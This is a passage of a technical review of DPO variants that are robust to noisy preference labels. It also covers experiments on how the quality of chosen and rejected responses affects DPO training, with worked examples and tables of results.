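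This test favours rDPO because the model is small, the flips are artificial and uniformly random, and the researchers knew the flip rate. The task is also easy. By the formula above, 10,000 pairs with 40% flips carry roughly as much information as 400 clean pairs, which was evidently enough to teach the model to write positive reviews.

The rate of wrong labels in real data is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic's dialogue data, compared the policies' accuracy on held-out pairs, and chose 0.1. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. The researchers tuned ε for rDPO and used the same value for conservative DPO, which may have put conservative DPO at a disadvantage.

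Liang and colleagues compared rDPO with DPO using two models and three datasets. Without added flips, when the labels were fairly good, rDPO scored below DPO in all six settings, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. With 20% flips it beat DPO in three settings, all with Llama-2-7B, and with 40% flips it beat DPO in all six, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. Conservative DPO did worse. Its win rate with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback was 76.3% without added flips and 58.9% with 40% flips, compared with 90.6% and 82.7% for DPO. On this evidence, rDPO is worth using when a developer has reason to think the labels are very noisy, but may slightly lower performance otherwise.

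### Giving less weight to pairs that the policy ranks the other way

Later methods do without a single known flip rate. Some of them treat disagreement between the policy and the label as a sign that the label may be wrong. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, which replaces the average DPO loss with

−β′ · log(average of exp(−ℓ/β′))

where ℓ is the DPO loss on a single pair. The effect is to multiply each pair's gradient by exp(−ℓ/β′), divided by the average of that quantity, so pairs with a high loss count for less. In Wu and colleagues' own toy example, a correctly labelled pair has a loss of 0.1 and a mislabelled one a loss of 1.0. With β′ = 0.1 they receive weights of 2.0 and almost zero. With the default, β′ = 1, the weights would be 1.42 and 0.58.

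The name stands for "distributionally robustifying", after a field of optimisation that trains models against the worst plausible version of the data. The formula instead favours reweightings of the dataset under which the policy already fits the labels best, which is closer to the opposite.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with up to 40% of the labels reversed. At 40%, the policy ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly with Dr. DPO, 57.1% with rDPO and 55.2% with DPO. The respective win rates against the dataset's chosen responses were 61.7%, 53.5% and 49.0%. Dr. DPO's 61.7% is hard to trust, because its win rate was lower (56.7%) with no labels reversed, even though it ranked more pairs correctly (66.2%).

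Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, learn the weights instead of fixing a formula for them. A small neural network looks at the difference and the sum of the two implicit rewards and outputs a weight for the pair. Such a network normally needs some clean labels to learn from. Qu and colleagues replace them with a consistency check, which works as follows:

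1. The policy takes a trial training step on the weighted pairs.
2. The researchers translate a sample of prompts into Chinese and back into English, leaving the responses alone.
3. They compare the policy's preferences before and after translation, using only pairs on which it gives one response a probability of at least 60%.
4. They adjust the weighting network so that these preferences change less, and then train the policy with the new weights.

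They trained Llama-2-7B and had GPT-5.1 compare each method's answers with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. Ties counted against the method, so it could win more often than it lost and still have a win rate below 50%. On Reddit summaries with 40% of the labels flipped, the learned weights won 61.1% of comparisons, rDPO 52.4%, Dr. DPO 49.6% and conservative DPO 11.0%. On dialogues with 40% flipped, the learned weights (40.6%), rDPO (41.4%) and Dr. DPO (39.9%) were almost level.

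A fixed weight of σ(m), which is Dr. DPO's default apart from the normalisation, did about as well as the learned weights on summaries with 30% of labels flipped (61.5% against 61.1%), but much worse with 40% flipped (49.4% against 61.1%). Qu and colleagues also trained the network on clean labels, which gave no consistent advantage over the consistency check. The check would probably miss a learned preference for long answers, because the policy would still prefer them after the prompt was translated.

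### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

ROPO, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, combines a new loss with filtering. The loss adds a second term to DPO's:

(4α/(1 + α)²) · (−log σ(m) + α · σ(−m))

The first term is the DPO loss, which grows without limit as the policy scores the rejected response further above the preferred one. The second never exceeds α, so its gradient fades when that gap is large. Liang and colleagues mostly set α to 14, which makes the second term dominant. The gradient weight is then greatest for pairs whose two responses the policy scores almost equally. As the gap grows, the weight falls to about a quarter of that maximum, whereas DPO's weight keeps rising.

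After a round of training, the researchers drop the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and train again. Unlike the confidence filter that Gao and colleagues tested, this step needs no reward model. It relies on the new loss because the DPO loss separates correct from reversed labels poorly.

On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed, Mistral-7B's win rate was 82.7% with DPO. The new loss alone raised it to 86.3%, and filtering added another 1.7 points. The loss contributed about twice as much as filtering in this comparison, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method. Without the added label flips, the new loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO.

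ROPO's largest reported gains are on Reddit summaries, where it raised Llama-2-7B from 35.2% to 79.2% with 40% of labels flipped. It also gained 22 points there with no labels flipped, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the original labels contain many errors. But ROPO also generates new responses and adds them to the training data, so better handling of labels may not explain the whole gain.

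### Estimating the chance that each label is wrong

A third approach estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and builds that into the loss. Let p = σ(m) be the probability that the policy assigns to the label as given. If labels flip with probability ε, the probability of observing this label is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so the natural loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. Like rDPO, it recovers the true preference when ε is right and the data are unlimited. But the loss on a single label can't exceed −log ε (1.6 at ε = 0.2) or fall below zero, whereas rDPO's loss has neither limit.

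Xu and colleagues use this loss in flipping-aware DPO, with a separate ε for every pair. A logistic regression predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. After a warm-up in which the regression starts training before the policy, training alternates between the two. If the estimated ε is 0.5, the pair has no effect on the policy. If it is higher, the gradient reverses and the policy learns to prefer the response labeled as worse.

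Xu and colleagues tested the method on label flips that depended on the pair. They built a random logistic model on the same kinds of features and reversed the labels of the pairs with the highest predicted flip probabilities. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, Llama-3.1-8B trained with flipping-aware DPO ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for DPO and 64.0% for rDPO. Its win rate against the SFT model was 68.5%, compared with about 56% for the other two. With the much smaller Pythia-1B, rDPO's accuracy was 47.7%, below both DPO's 51.9% and chance. One would expect this kind of failure when errors concentrate in certain pairs and rDPO amplifies them.

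The test favors flipping-aware DPO because the flips came from the same family of models that the method fits. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving the regression only the length features, but accuracy on UltraFeedback with Pythia-1B was no lower at 40% flips than at 10%. This suggests that length alone was enough to identify most of the flips.

Real bias may be harder to detect because swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves all of the features unchanged. The regression can learn that labels are unreliable when two responses differ greatly in length, but not that they are unreliable when the longer response has won. It would need to learn the latter to detect the bias of the judge that favours long answers.

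*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (LCPO; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the reliability of each labeller instead of each pair. It defines reliability as the labeller's probability of being right, and alternates between two steps. The first step combines the labeller's reliability with the policy's current preference to compute w, the probability that a particular label is correct. The second step trains the policy on a mixed label, with weight w on the label as given and 1 − w on its reverse. It also moves each labeller's reliability towards the average w of their labels.

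Suppose that a labeller is right 80% of the time and that the policy ranks a pair the other way with a margin of 3. The policy's probability for the labelled preference, p, is then 0.05, and the estimated probability that the label is right, w, is 0.17. The gradient weight is w − p = 0.12, so training still moves the policy towards the label, but only about an eighth as strongly as under DPO. Cao and colleagues suggest that training on such a pair moves the policy towards the reverse of the label, but the weight is positive for any labeller who is right more than half the time. LCPO and flipping-aware DPO have the same gradient when they assign a label the same chance of being wrong, and they differ only in how they estimate that chance.

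Cao and colleagues added LCPO to DPO and three related algorithms, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and report win-rate gains of up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark. They also prove that LCPO finds each labeller's true reliability if the policy's preference probabilities are already accurate, but in practice the policy has to learn those probabilities from the same noisy labels. When one AI judge has labelled the whole dataset, there are no other labellers to compare it with, so LCPO can estimate only a single overall reliability rate.

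### Planning for the worst case, and what it costs

Some labellers can give a probability instead of a single choice. For example, one can ask an AI judge the same question ten times and count its answers. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents DPO-PRO, which takes such a probability q and assumes that the true probability lies between q − √(ρq(1 − q)) and q + √(ρq(1 − q)). It trains on whichever end of that range gives the current policy the higher loss. A larger ρ widens the range.

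If q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, a policy that already prefers the right response trains as if q were 0.67. If q = 0.6, the range is 0.45 to 0.75. Because this range includes 0.5, any preference between the two responses raises the policy's loss, so the policy learns to prefer neither. DPO-PRO is therefore a form of label smoothing that acts most strongly on ambiguous pairs.

Kim and colleagues first tested it on UltraFeedback, with Phi-3-mini as the policy and GPT-4o-mini comparing its answers with the dataset's chosen responses. The win rates (%) were:

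| Method | No added flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| DPO-PRO, three values of ρ | 40.3–43.2 | 33.3–35.2 | 28.0–29.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |

With no added flips, DPO-PRO scored 0.5 to 3.4 points below DPO, and it still trailed when 30% of labels were flipped. It beat DPO only at 60%, where most labels are wrong. At that level a method does better by learning less from its data, so the result is weak evidence about performance on realistic labels. The deficit without added flips is also uncertain, because two of the three DPO-PRO settings beat DPO there when scored by a reward model.

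The public-health application gave different results. The nonprofit ARMMAN runs a mobile health programme for mothers, and in Kim and colleagues' simulation its staff can call only 210 of 2,100 mothers each week. The language model turns an instruction such as "prioritize older individuals" into a formula that scores which mothers to call, and a planning algorithm uses the formula to decide the calls. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair of formulas ten times, based on the calls they led to. This produced 9,500 preference pairs from 190 instructions.

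Kim and colleagues scored the results with formulas that people had written for the same instructions. Without added label flips, DPO averaged 5,465, and the DPO-PRO settings ranged from 5,531 to 5,797. With 30% label flips, DPO scored 5,707 and DPO-PRO scored 5,791 to 5,905. When GPT-4o-mini compared the outcomes, neither method was consistently better.

Every method's average went up when the researchers randomly flipped some labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels were already so unreliable that the flips kept the model from fitting spurious patterns in them. If so, the labels contained errors even without added flips, and DPO-PRO's lead in that condition doesn't contradict its small drop in performance on UltraFeedback.

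### Hard pairs and mislabelled pairs look alike

When a policy and a label rank a pair differently, either may be wrong. If the label is correct, the pair is exactly what the policy needs to learn from, but several of these methods treat the label as a probable error. The gradient weights show how the losses differ. They can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the losses have different scales. The flip rate is 0.2 for losses that need one.

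| Loss | Policy agrees with the label (m = 3) | Policy nearly undecided (m = 0.3) | Policy disagrees (m = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.047 | 0.426 | 0.953 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.153 | 0.226 | 0.753 |
| rDPO | 0.381 | 0.759 | 1.286 |
| Flipping-aware DPO, LCPO | 0.035 | 0.269 | 0.119 |
| ROPO (α = 14) | 0.169 | 0.958 | 0.394 |
| Dr. DPO (β′ = 1, before normalisation) | 0.045 | 0.244 | 0.045 |

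The objection does not apply to conservative DPO and rDPO, because their gradients still give the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to the label. The other methods give the most weight to pairs where the policy's margin is near zero. ROPO and Dr. DPO use only the margin, so they treat a hard pair the same as a mislabelled pair with the same margin.

The low weights are defensible on average. If the policy's probabilities are accurate and a fifth of the labels are wrong, a label that contradicts a margin of 3 has only a 17% chance of being right. But the probabilities are least likely to be accurate on questions the policy systematically gets wrong. If an SFT model favours fluent but false answers, correct labels that contradict it will look like errors.

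The confusion appears to be substantial. Among the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO loss, Liang and colleagues found that 60% had reversed labels, compared with 34% when they ranked pairs by the DPO loss. Even with the ROPO loss, 40% of the pairs marked for removal had labels that nobody had flipped, although some of those labels may have been wrong from the start.

In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the weights separated flipped pairs from unflipped ones much less clearly when more labels were flipped. With 20% flips on Reddit summaries, unflipped pairs received an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flips on dialogues, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50, presumably because the policy had learned from the errors.

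Losing some hard pairs may not matter much. Cao and colleagues mention a method that deliberately removes pairs that are too difficult for the model, whether or not their labels are right. ROPO also recovers some information from the pairs it discards. For each one, the policy generates new responses to the prompt, and ROPO forms new pairs that treat the original responses as better than the policy's own. It then adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the training data. On UltraFeedback without added flips, this step raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 89.4% to 91.1%. With 40% of labels flipped, it lowered the win rate from 88.1% to 87.7%.

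## Experiments that vary the quality of the data and hold the method fixed

In the experiments so far, researchers reversed labels or changed the loss but mostly left the responses unchanged. Others keep ordinary DPO and change the dataset to find out which properties of a preference pair matter besides a correct label.

### One model trained on fourteen datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made an early and broad comparison. They took Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, and trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because they tried two ways of labelling it. They then averaged each model's scores over six categories of benchmark. The model scored 56.8 before DPO and between 51.5 and 61.0 afterwards. Some of the results were:

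| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Anthropic dialogues | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
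| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspects | AI | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Most of the benefit was in truthfulness and instruction following. Scores for factual knowledge stayed within a point of the SFT model's on every dataset, so DPO on these data added little factual knowledge.

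The lowest average came from training on 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Training on these votes cut the safety score by 34 points. Without the safety category, the model would have averaged 50.2, slightly above the SFT model's 49.8, so its low average is weaker evidence of poor data than it seems. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the visitors generally prefer more toxic responses. If so, the labels may accurately record what visitors liked and still be wrong for a developer who wants a cautious model.

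### Labels or responses?

Ivison and colleagues concluded that the quality of the labels matters more than the quality of the responses. Part of their evidence is that labels built from separate scores for each aspect of a response did well. On UltraFeedback, the model trained on pairs based on the average of GPT-4's aspect scores did 0.7 points better than the one trained on pairs based on GPT-4's overall score. HelpSteer, which also scores each aspect separately, has a seventeenth as many pairs as the Anthropic dialogues but did about as well.

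They also sorted the 17 models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses into strong, middle and weak groups, and built 10,000 pairs from each group's responses. Training on the strong group's pairs gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weak group. Responses from GPT-4 and its nearest rivals were therefore no more useful than those from much weaker models.

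This is weak evidence that labels matter more than responses. The two ways of labelling UltraFeedback differed by 0.7 points, and the three groups of responses differed by 0.8. Two strong responses were also probably closer in quality than two weak ones, since the strong models' average scores ranged from 4.12 to 4.50 on GPT-4's five-point scale and the weak models' from 2.57 to 3.44. This smaller gap could have cancelled a benefit from better responses.

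### DPO and PPO on the same data

On five of the datasets, Ivison and colleagues also trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to train the policy with PPO. PPO did better than DPO on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Under DPO, the best and worst of these five datasets were 6.3 points apart, so the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. On UltraFeedback, DPO took nine hours, while PPO took three days after ten hours of training the reward model.

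Better reward models helped PPO less than one would expect. When a 70-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, its picks averaged 61.1 on a subset of the benchmarks, against 56.9 for a 13-billion-parameter model's picks. Policies trained with PPO averaged 62.8 with the larger reward model and 62.2 with the smaller one, and most of that difference came from grade-school maths.

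### Five grades of response for every prompt

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the chosen and the rejected response separately. Their policy was the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, which is based on Llama 3.1. They collected responses from several sources to 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset. They scored every response with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and used the scores to select a best, high, medium, low and worst response to each prompt.

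In one design the chosen response was always the best one and the rejected response varied. In the other the rejected response was always the worst one and the chosen response varied. Every DPO run used a β of 0.1, and the results are averages of three runs. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, on which a GPT-4 judge compares the policy's answers with a fixed opponent's and a correction offsets the judge's taste for long answers. The SFT model's win rate was 12.7%. After DPO the win rates (%) were:

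| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best increased the win rate by 10.7 points. Varying the quality of the rejected response changed the win rate by only 2.9 points, even though its average reward score covered a wider range (5.3, compared with 4.0 for the chosen response). Per point of reward score, the chosen response affected the win rate about five times as much.

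Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected response changes. This is true for Open Assistant 2 but not for UltraFeedback, where the win rate and the scores on two of the other four benchmarks rise at each step as the rejected response gets worse, though the effect is small.

### Separating quality from the quality gap

When the rejected response stays the same, a better chosen response also widens the quality gap, so either change could explain the higher win rate. Pan and colleagues therefore built four more datasets from UltraFeedback, with high or low chosen quality and a large or small gap. They then made two more by combining the chosen responses from one dataset with the rejected responses from another.

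| Dataset | Average score of chosen response | Average gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

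With the gap held nearly constant, higher quality added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. A larger gap seemed to add 4.6 points at high quality and 3.0 at low quality, but the chosen responses in those comparisons were also better. When the chosen responses were identical, a larger gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

If the Skywork scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, even a small gap of 1.34 means that the better response would win 79% of comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that widening an already clear difference helps little, but it does not test pairs whose responses are almost equally good.

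### Quality as a reward model defines it

DPO itself needs no reward model, but all of these results depend on one. Pan and colleagues counted a response as high-quality if Skywork scored it highly, and they used the same scores to decide which response in each pair was chosen. They accept that such scores are imperfect but argue that responses from so many sources need a single scale. They also compared Skywork with an AI judge on 10,000 prompts where the two ranked the responses differently, and DPO worked better on the data that Skywork had selected.

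That defence shows that the scores are useful for training, but not that they measure quality in general. The other benchmarks give some reason for caution. On UltraFeedback, the two designs produced these gains, in points:

| Benchmark | Chosen response improves from low to best | Rejected response worsens from high to worst |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (an AI judge's preference) | 10.7 | 2.9 |
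| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The chosen response had a much larger effect than the rejected one only on AlpacaEval 2. On maths and checkable instructions, the rejected response had a slightly larger effect. One explanation is that Skywork and the AlpacaEval judge rate similar qualities highly, so a policy trained towards high Skywork scores does especially well on that benchmark. Another is that these data barely affect maths or instruction-following, in which case the small differences in the last two rows mean little.

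*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) objects more generally that scores from an outside model treat quality as a property of the data alone, although a pair's usefulness also depends on the model being trained. One of Pan and colleagues' own experiments supports this. For 10% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from the SFT model and paired the highest-scoring one with the existing chosen response. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Doing this for 20% of the prompts did no better, and when the chosen responses were poor, the gain was at most 1.9 points.

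Pan and colleagues say the chosen responses in these mixtures stayed the same, but the procedure they describe would replace a chosen response with any sampled response that outscored it. If the chosen responses did stay the same, replacing a tenth of the rejected responses with the model's own text had a larger effect than lowering their quality from high to worst, so the source of a rejected response can evidently matter even when its score does not.

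### How much of the gain is imitation

When the chosen responses are good, DPO may work largely because the policy imitates them. Pan and colleagues tested this by continuing SFT on only the best responses. On UltraFeedback, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, while DPO with the best and worst responses reached 36.5%. On Open Assistant 2, SFT reached 18.7% and DPO reached 20.9%.

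DPO's lead over continued SFT was clearer on other benchmarks. When trained on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, 64.8 on MMLU and 77.4 on IFEval, while continued SFT scored 57.1, 61.6 and 74.1. The rejected responses therefore helped in ways that barely appear in the AlpacaEval results.

Pan and colleagues ran the SFT comparison to check a theorem about a special form of DPO, in which the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy writes each rejected response. While the margin m is close to zero, the weight σ(−m) in the DPO gradient is close to one half for every pair. The term for the rejected response then averages out to zero, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1: pushing down each response in proportion to how often the policy writes it has no net effect. Only the push towards the chosen response remains, which is what SFT does. The next term in the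 approximation supplies a penalty for leaving the reference model:

gradient ≈ (β/2) · ∇(SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π₀))

In the experiment, this form of DPO and continued SFT gave similar win rates, 37.6% versus 35.8% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% versus 18.7% on Open Assistant 2. The approximation fails once margins grow and the weight falls well below one half. It also requires rejected responses to be sampled from the current policy. When rejected responses come from a fixed dataset, their contribution to the gradient does not average to zero, so the theorem can't explain why their quality mattered so little in the five-grade experiments.

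### A formula that treats both responses alike

A second theorem covers fixed datasets. Let p₊(y|x) be the probability that y appears as the chosen response to prompt x, and p₋(y|x) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the dataset draws the two responses independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · (p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x))^(1/β)

The result does not require the labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model. The case of two responses, A and B, shows why. In the dataset, A is chosen over B with frequency p₊(A) · p₋(B), and B is chosen over A with frequency p₊(B) · p₋(A). DPO fits the ratio of these frequencies, which is p₊(A)/p₋(A) divided by p₊(B)/p₋(B).

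Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives each the same probability, and β is 1:

| Response | Chosen probability | Rejected probability | Ratio | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.714 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.048 |

The ratios add up to 4.2, and dividing each by that sum gives the policy's probability for each answer. Setting β to 0.1, as in the experiments, would raise each ratio to the tenth power, and the policy would almost always answer A. In practice, training stops long before the policy reaches that optimum.

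When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the trained policy equals the distribution of chosen responses, so the chosen responses set a ceiling on the policy. Pan and colleagues mention this case and read the formula as showing that the ceiling holds in general, but in the example the policy gives A more probability than the chosen data do.

In the formula, doubling a response's chosen probability has the same effect as halving its rejected probability. Suppose the chosen responses are no better than the reference model's, with a probability of one third each, and the rejected probabilities are 0.053, 0.158 and 0.789. The ratios of chosen to rejected probability are again in the proportion 3 to 1 to 0.2, so the trained policy is the same as before, but all of the improvement now comes from the rejected responses.

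Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive a general result for chosen responses that come from the reference model π₀. DPO then reaches a target policy π* when the rejected responses follow a distribution proportional to π₀ · (π₀/π*)^β. The rejected data should therefore contain more of the responses that the target policy would write less often than the reference model does. Experiments in which a strong model improves after training on pairs from two weaker models also suggest that chosen responses need not be excellent if the quality gap is right.

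The claim that chosen responses matter more therefore needs a further assumption. Pan and colleagues argue that two very different sets of rejected responses can still lead to similar policies, provided that they differ only where chosen responses are rare. For example, if β is 1 and the reference is again uniform, four responses, ordered from good to terrible, might have chosen probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04. With rejected probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the trained policy gives the good response a probability of 0.77. If the rejected data become worse, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, the policy still gives the good response a probability of 0.73.

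But the result changes if the rejected data almost never include the third response, which is bad but not terrible. With rejected probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.69, the good response falls to 0.44 and the third rises to 0.44, because the data contain almost no evidence that the third is worse than the others. The argument holds only if the rejected data cover the mistakes the policy might make.

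*3D-Properties* (2024) and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) claim the opposite, that the rejected response influences training more. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, the loss is 20 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected probability as to the same change in the chosen one. But equal changes in the two log probabilities have equal and opposite effects on the loss, as the DPO gradient shows. Neither calculation settles which response matters more for the finished policy, because that also depends on which responses gain the probability that the rejected one loses.

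### Responses that no pair contains

Pan and colleagues' formula does not cover responses that never appear in the data, because both of their probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined. Another of their theorems holds that if a good response is absent from the preference data, a step of DPO leaves its probability unchanged, so the policy can't learn to write excellent responses from a dataset that has none.

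The proof assumes that training can adjust the log ratio of each response independently. The conclusion then follows immediately, because no pair includes the missing response. But probabilities must add up to 1, so the log ratios can't all change independently. Suppose that A, B and C have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, each with its own adjustable score, and that A is preferred to B in the only pair. If training raises A's score by 1 and lowers B's by 1, C's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.38, even though C isn't in the pair. If A had started at 0.6 and B at 0.1, C's probability would have fallen to 0.15.

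*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which the data is a single pair that prefers A to B. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever B has a probability of zero, so a policy that answers A 10% of the time and an unseen response C 90% of the time minimizes the loss. In the paper's experiment with a small neural network, DPO training raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

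A language model also shares its parameters among all responses, so training on one response affects the probability of others, which can help. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes a simulation with 100 possible responses, each described by 16 features, and 10,000 preference pairs that covered only half of the responses and left out the best one. DPO still raised the best response's probability, while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. Because the responses shared features, the policy could learn from the pairs which features made a response good. When the researchers removed the shared features, unseen responses still gained probability on average, but DPO could favour poor ones over the best.

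The theorem holds only in a weaker form, in which no pair directly raises or lowers the probability of a response missing from the data. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) relies on this weaker version. It finds that better-written instructions improve both the best and the worst of 16 sampled responses, and argues that the resulting pairs are more useful because they include more good chosen responses and fewer rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from the chosen ones.

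Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that shared parameters can also do harm. They trained small models on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Each word has a vector in the model's output layer, and training moves the model in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share largely cancels out, and the remaining difference can point towards "Yes".

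The same happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe prompt twice, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained the model with DPO on the resulting pairs. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least alike in the model's internal representations, the refusal rate rose. Near-identical pairs can therefore do harm. Pan and colleagues' experiments did not isolate such pairs, since even their small-gap datasets had fairly clear average differences.

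## Training a stronger model on pairs from two weaker ones

Pan and colleagues concluded that good chosen responses matter most. If so, a developer needs responses better than the policy's own, which become harder to find as the policy improves. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can also improve by training on pairs of responses that are both worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other.

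Geng and colleagues hypothesize that preference pairs meeting two conditions occur naturally. First, the chosen response is no better than what the policy can already write, so SFT on it would not help. Second, DPO on the pair still makes the policy better than the chosen response. They do not claim that every quality gap has this effect.

The idea came from a pilot experiment with UltraFeedback. The researchers removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

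### A test with bold headings

In a toy version of the problem, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes 5.9 on average when a prompt asks for bold sections. The researchers had the same model write responses with an exact number of headings, and trained it on these in several ways:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
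|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the policy to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number it wrote towards three. Training it to prefer three headings to two taught it to favour more headings, and it wrote far more than any response in the data. Reversing the pairs made it write fewer, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the direction of the difference within each pair caused the change.

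No training response had close to 81 headings, so this is further evidence that DPO can make responses outside the data more probable. The result also conflicts with Pan and colleagues' remark that one can't reasonably expect a policy to write much better responses than the chosen ones. But the trained policy put nearly every word in bold. It could learn from the pairs that three headings beat two, but not how many would be too many. SFT on nine headings also overshot, so exaggeration is not unique to DPO.

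A second test used pairs of responses that differed in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the chosen responses were all the model's own, so none was better than what it could already produce.

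### Replacing the Tülu 3 recipe

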